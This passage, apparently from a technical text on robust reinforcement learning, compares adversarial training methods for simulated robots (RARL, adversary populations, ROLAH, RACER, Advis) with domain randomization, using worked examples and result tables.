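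This matters for RARL, which freezes one network while it trains the other for a set number of updates. A turn may end before the network being trained reaches its best reply, so RARL may or may not overshoot. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that stopping each turn early would reduce overshooting, but they also object that RARL's value estimates don't take the adversary's current choice as an input, so the estimates go out of date whenever the adversary changes. They also cite earlier work that found RARL unstable on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control.

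Researchers disagree about how far the adversary should move in each round. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) uses rock-paper-scissors to argue for the combination in the last row of the table, where one side takes a small step and the other replies fully. If both sides reply fully in that game, they cycle through rock, paper and scissors. But *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) found that simultaneous steps consistently reached the best solution for a classifier trained on two kinds of data, and that training was less stable when the adversary took up to 100 steps for each of the classifier's.

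Small steps don't always work either. In the example, the terms −x² and y² pull both sides back towards zero. Without them, the function is a multiple of xy, and simultaneous steps move away from the solution at any step size. *Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance* (2017) uses f(x, y) = xy to show how badly plain gradient steps can fail, and notes that adjusting the learning rate hardly helps. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) explains that if the sides take turns on this function, they circle the solution without approaching it.

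Tanabe and colleagues also compared the two approaches on robots, using DDPG to train both RARL and their own method, which takes simultaneous steps. Their method had the higher mean worst-case return on all 19 tasks. On the half-cheetah with uncertain friction, its worst-case return was 2,240 and RARL's was −550. RARL's average return there was −460, so it had failed to learn the task rather than learned to be too cautious. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the gap to the optimisation strategy, but their method also gives the critic the system parameters and keeps several candidates for the worst system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simultaneous steps.

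### A robot that leans into the wind

Training against a single adversary can produce a policy that isn't robust, even when training converges smoothly. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies a wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It still leans north when the wind drops, and may fall over.

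To see why training can get stuck there, suppose the return is 100 − 25(l − w)², where l is the robot's lean and w is the wind, both between −1 (south) and 1 (north).

| Lean | North wind | South wind | No wind | Average of north and south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully north | 100 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Upright | 75 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| Fully south | 0 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Walking upright has the highest worst-case return, 75. But if training begins with a full north wind, the robot gradually learns to lean into it. At a lean of 0.9, the robot scores 99.75. A slightly weaker north wind would raise its score, so an adversary that changes the wind in small steps leaves it at full strength. A full south wind would cut the score to about 10, but the adversary never reaches it in small steps. Training ends with a robot that leans fully north and scores 100 in the north wind but 0 in a full south wind.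 If the adversary could jump to the south wind, the robot would learn to lean south, the adversary would jump back, and training would never settle.

The example has no pure Nash equilibrium, because for any single lean and single wind, at least one side could gain by changing its choice alone. It has a mixed equilibrium, in which the adversary picks north or south with equal probability at the start of each episode. Walking upright has the highest average return against that mixture, so the robot learns the policy with the highest worst-case return.

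A standard adversary network can't produce this mixture. It usually outputs either a fixed push for each state or a normal distribution from which a new push is drawn at every step. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that if the distribution is narrow, the robot can counteract the average push, and if it is wide, the robot learns that pushes cancel out over time. In neither case does the robot learn to handle a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

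A trainer who expects wind can get the same mixture from domain randomization by drawing one direction per episode, as described earlier.

### Training against a population of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues tried to approximate such a mixture with several adversaries. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), works as follows:

1. Initialise the policy and n adversary networks at random.
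2. At the start of each episode, pick one adversary with equal probability. At every step, it adds its own action to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the policy on all of them with PPO. Update each adversary only on the episodes in which it took part, with the robot's reward reversed.
4. Repeat, for 700 rounds of 100,000 simulation steps in the experiments.

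If the robot learns to lean north, any adversary that pushes from the south gains an advantage. RAP doesn't force the adversaries to differ, so it relies on their random starting weights and noise in the updates to make them differ. The policy maximises an average over the adversaries, so RAP combines min-max training with averaging.

To test whether one adversary is enough, Vinitsky and colleagues took policies from separate training runs and swapped their adversaries, running each pairing for 20 episodes. Policies trained with one adversary scored well against their own but very poorly against those from other runs. Policies trained with three adversaries still scored well against nearly all the others. This could be because adversaries in a population are weaker, since each gets only part of the training experience that a single adversary would get. The researchers acknowledge this and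 rely on tests with changed physics to show that the policies are more robust.

Those tests used three simulated robots, with ten training runs per method. The validation set varied torso mass and overall friction over a grid, and domain randomization trained on the same ranges. The test set had eight further cases per robot, which gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and others the lowest. The scores are average returns.

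| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
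| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The clearest gain was on the hopper, where a policy trained against three adversaries scored 75% higher on the test set than one trained against a single adversary, and almost matched domain randomization. The hopper's test score peaked at about three adversaries and generally declined as more were added, perhaps because each adversary then had less experience to learn from. On the ant, using several adversaries made hardly any difference.

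Averages are an odd way to judge a method meant to protect against bad cases. The methods compare differently when the tests are scored individually. The next table shows each method's lowest mean score among the eight tests.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
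| Ant | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

The hopper trained with three adversaries scored over 2,000 on five tests and about 600 on the other three. The hopper trained with domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. The two methods had nearly the same average score, but domain randomization did much better in the worst case. The ant's lowest score was higher when it was trained with one adversary than with three or five.

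The researchers also used the validation scores to choose the training settings for every method, because a high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak. The adversarial policies therefore benefited from some knowledge of the changed systems. An engineer with no such systems to test on might choose worse settings.

### Averaging can fail in training too

The half-cheetah is the exception in both tables. Domain randomization did worse there than a plain policy trained on one system, even on the systems it had trained on, and it also did worse on each of the eight further tests. Bad luck in a few runs is unlikely to explain this, because its scores varied less than the plain policy's on seven of those tests.

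Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame optimisation for the failure of domain randomization when friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. It did best with a range of 0.5 to 1.5. If these figures are multipliers, as the description of the experiment suggests, the first range left out the standard friction of 1.0. The policy would then have learned to run only on floors more slippery than normal, which may have led it to a poor running style that further training didn't correct.

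Averaging, like min-max training, can therefore miss its own objective, but its failure was easy to detect. The trainer can run the plain policy on the same random systems and compare the two averages. A poor min-max policy is harder to detect because it can look excellent until someone finds the right adversary.

### Concentrating on the most harmful adversaries

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, argue that RAP dilutes the worst case because it averages over all the adversaries. Their method, ROLAH, also trains a group of adversaries, but each round it estimates how much harm each one does and updates only the k most harmful. The policy then trains on its average return against those k, an objective similar to CVaR.

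They also ask how many adversaries are enough. Suppose a randomly drawn adversary has probability q of being almost as harmful as the worst one possible. To include such an adversary with probability 1 − δ, the trainer needs at least

ln δ / ln(1 − q)

draws. With q and δ both at 1%, the answer is 459, the same figure as for testing a finished controller, because the calculation is the same. For an adversary that is itself a neural network, q is probably far below 1%. Dong and colleagues accept that the conditions of their theorems are hard to meet in practice, so ROLAH trains its adversaries instead of only drawing them.

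In the hardest test, they froze each finished policy and trained new adversaries against it. They rescaled the returns so that higher is better.

| Robot | No adversary in training | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Walker, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

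ROLAH was clearly the best of these methods against new adversaries. RAP did no better than RARL on the walker, and scored half as much as ordinary training when nothing disturbed the robot. Training against a population of adversaries is evidently not a reliable fix on its own. The comparison doesn't include domain randomization.

### Restraining the adversary

Two methods from 2026 start from a different complaint, that the adversary often becomes too strong for the policy to learn anything. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, replace the usual objective with a ratio:

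total cost of the episode / total squared size of the disturbances.

The policy is trained to lower the ratio of cost to squared force, and the adversary is trained to raise it. Pushing harder therefore helps the adversary only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force. For example, if the push is 10% stronger at every step, the squared force rises by 21%, so the cost has to rise by more than 21%. Using the ratio changes the size of the policy's updates but not their direction. The idea resembles H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee stress that their method lacks the guarantee H-infinity control provides.

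They trained each method 20 times on two balancing tasks and included domain randomization, which varied the masses of the parts. The tests applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. These are the costs for a single pendulum on a cart, where lower is better:

| Training method | Undisturbed | Strongest force | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
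| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomization did best on the masses, which it had trained on, and worst on the force, which it had not. The ratio method wasn't the best in any column.

It did far better on a double pendulum, which is harder to balance and ends the episode if it falls. Without any disturbance, its cost was 0.08, about a thirteenth of domain randomization's. Under a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of its episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods in the main comparison. Its cost was also the lowest for eight of nine combinations of masses. The exception was a light lower link with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for another adversarial method. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained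 one would damage training most.

A policy trained with random forces did worse on the double pendulum, with a cost of 2.54 against 0.62 under a constant force of 2. But the random forces changed at every step during training, so they would largely have cancelled out. A fairer comparison would have drawn one force per episode and held it. Averaged over all the mass combinations, the difference between the ratio method and random forces was within the noise.

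Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, discourage the adversary from pushing when the robot is already close to falling. Their method, RACER, computes a risk score from quantities such as torso height and reduces the adversary's reward in risky states. The adversary therefore pushes mostly while the robot is stable enough to learn from it. On a simulated walker, this led to higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk, while pushing harder in risky states made training much worse.

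RACER also penalizes disagreement between its critics. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating returns. An adversary makes the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. RACER's penalty is proportional to the square of the disagreement, scaled to the typical size of the estimates.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished policies against newly trained adversaries, with five training runs per method:

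| Task | RARL | QARL, the method RACER builds on | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean on every task, but with five runs and standard deviations this large, none of its leads over the second-best of the three methods exceeds twice the standard error. On the hopper, its standard deviation is as large as its mean, so some runs must have failed almost completely. Wu and colleagues don't compare RACER with domain randomization.

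### Estimating the worst case from recorded episodes

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, avoid training an adversary at all. Their method, Advis, deals with errors in what the robot observes, such as a faulty joint reading, and not with changes in mass or friction. It estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes:

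1. Calculate how far the policy's output could move if every observation were wrong by up to a chosen amount.
2. Within those limits, find the action probabilities that make good actions least likely and bad actions most likely.
3. Weight each recorded episode by how much more or less likely its actions would have been under those probabilities.
4. Use the weighted average return as an estimate of the return under attack, and train the policy to keep it high or close to the normal return.

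The weights in step 3 can easily become extreme because they multiply over the steps of an episode. If each of 100 actions is 10% more likely under attack, the episode's weight is about 13,800. Advis therefore works with short stretches of each episode, uses averages less sensitive to extreme weights, and increases the allowed error gradually.

With a similar batch size to its rivals, Advis took about 40% longer to train than plain PPO. The other robust methods took between 1.9 and 3.9 times as long as PPO. It also had the highest return under the strongest attack found for each robot:

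| Robot | Advis, no attack | Advis, strongest attack | Best rival, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 4,028 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 1,129 |
| Walker | 4,627 | 2,155 | 1,624 |

Without an attack, however, several rivals did better, and the best of them scored 3,555 on the hopper and 6,403 on the walker. Each method had three training runs, and the comparison again left out domain randomization. Advis shows that a policy can be trained for bad cases without the unstable contest between two learners, but only for observation errors, where the trainer can calculate limits on the policy's response.

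Andam and colleagues also show how hard it is to check a worst-case claim. They tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The most damaging attackers mostly differed from one policy to another, so a small, fixed set can make a weak policy look robust. One rival method scored 5,666 on the half-cheetah without an attack and −89 under the strongest attack. Testing all six methods took about 8,300 hours of processor time per robot. By contrast, estimating an average return over a set of systems takes only a modest number of random draws.
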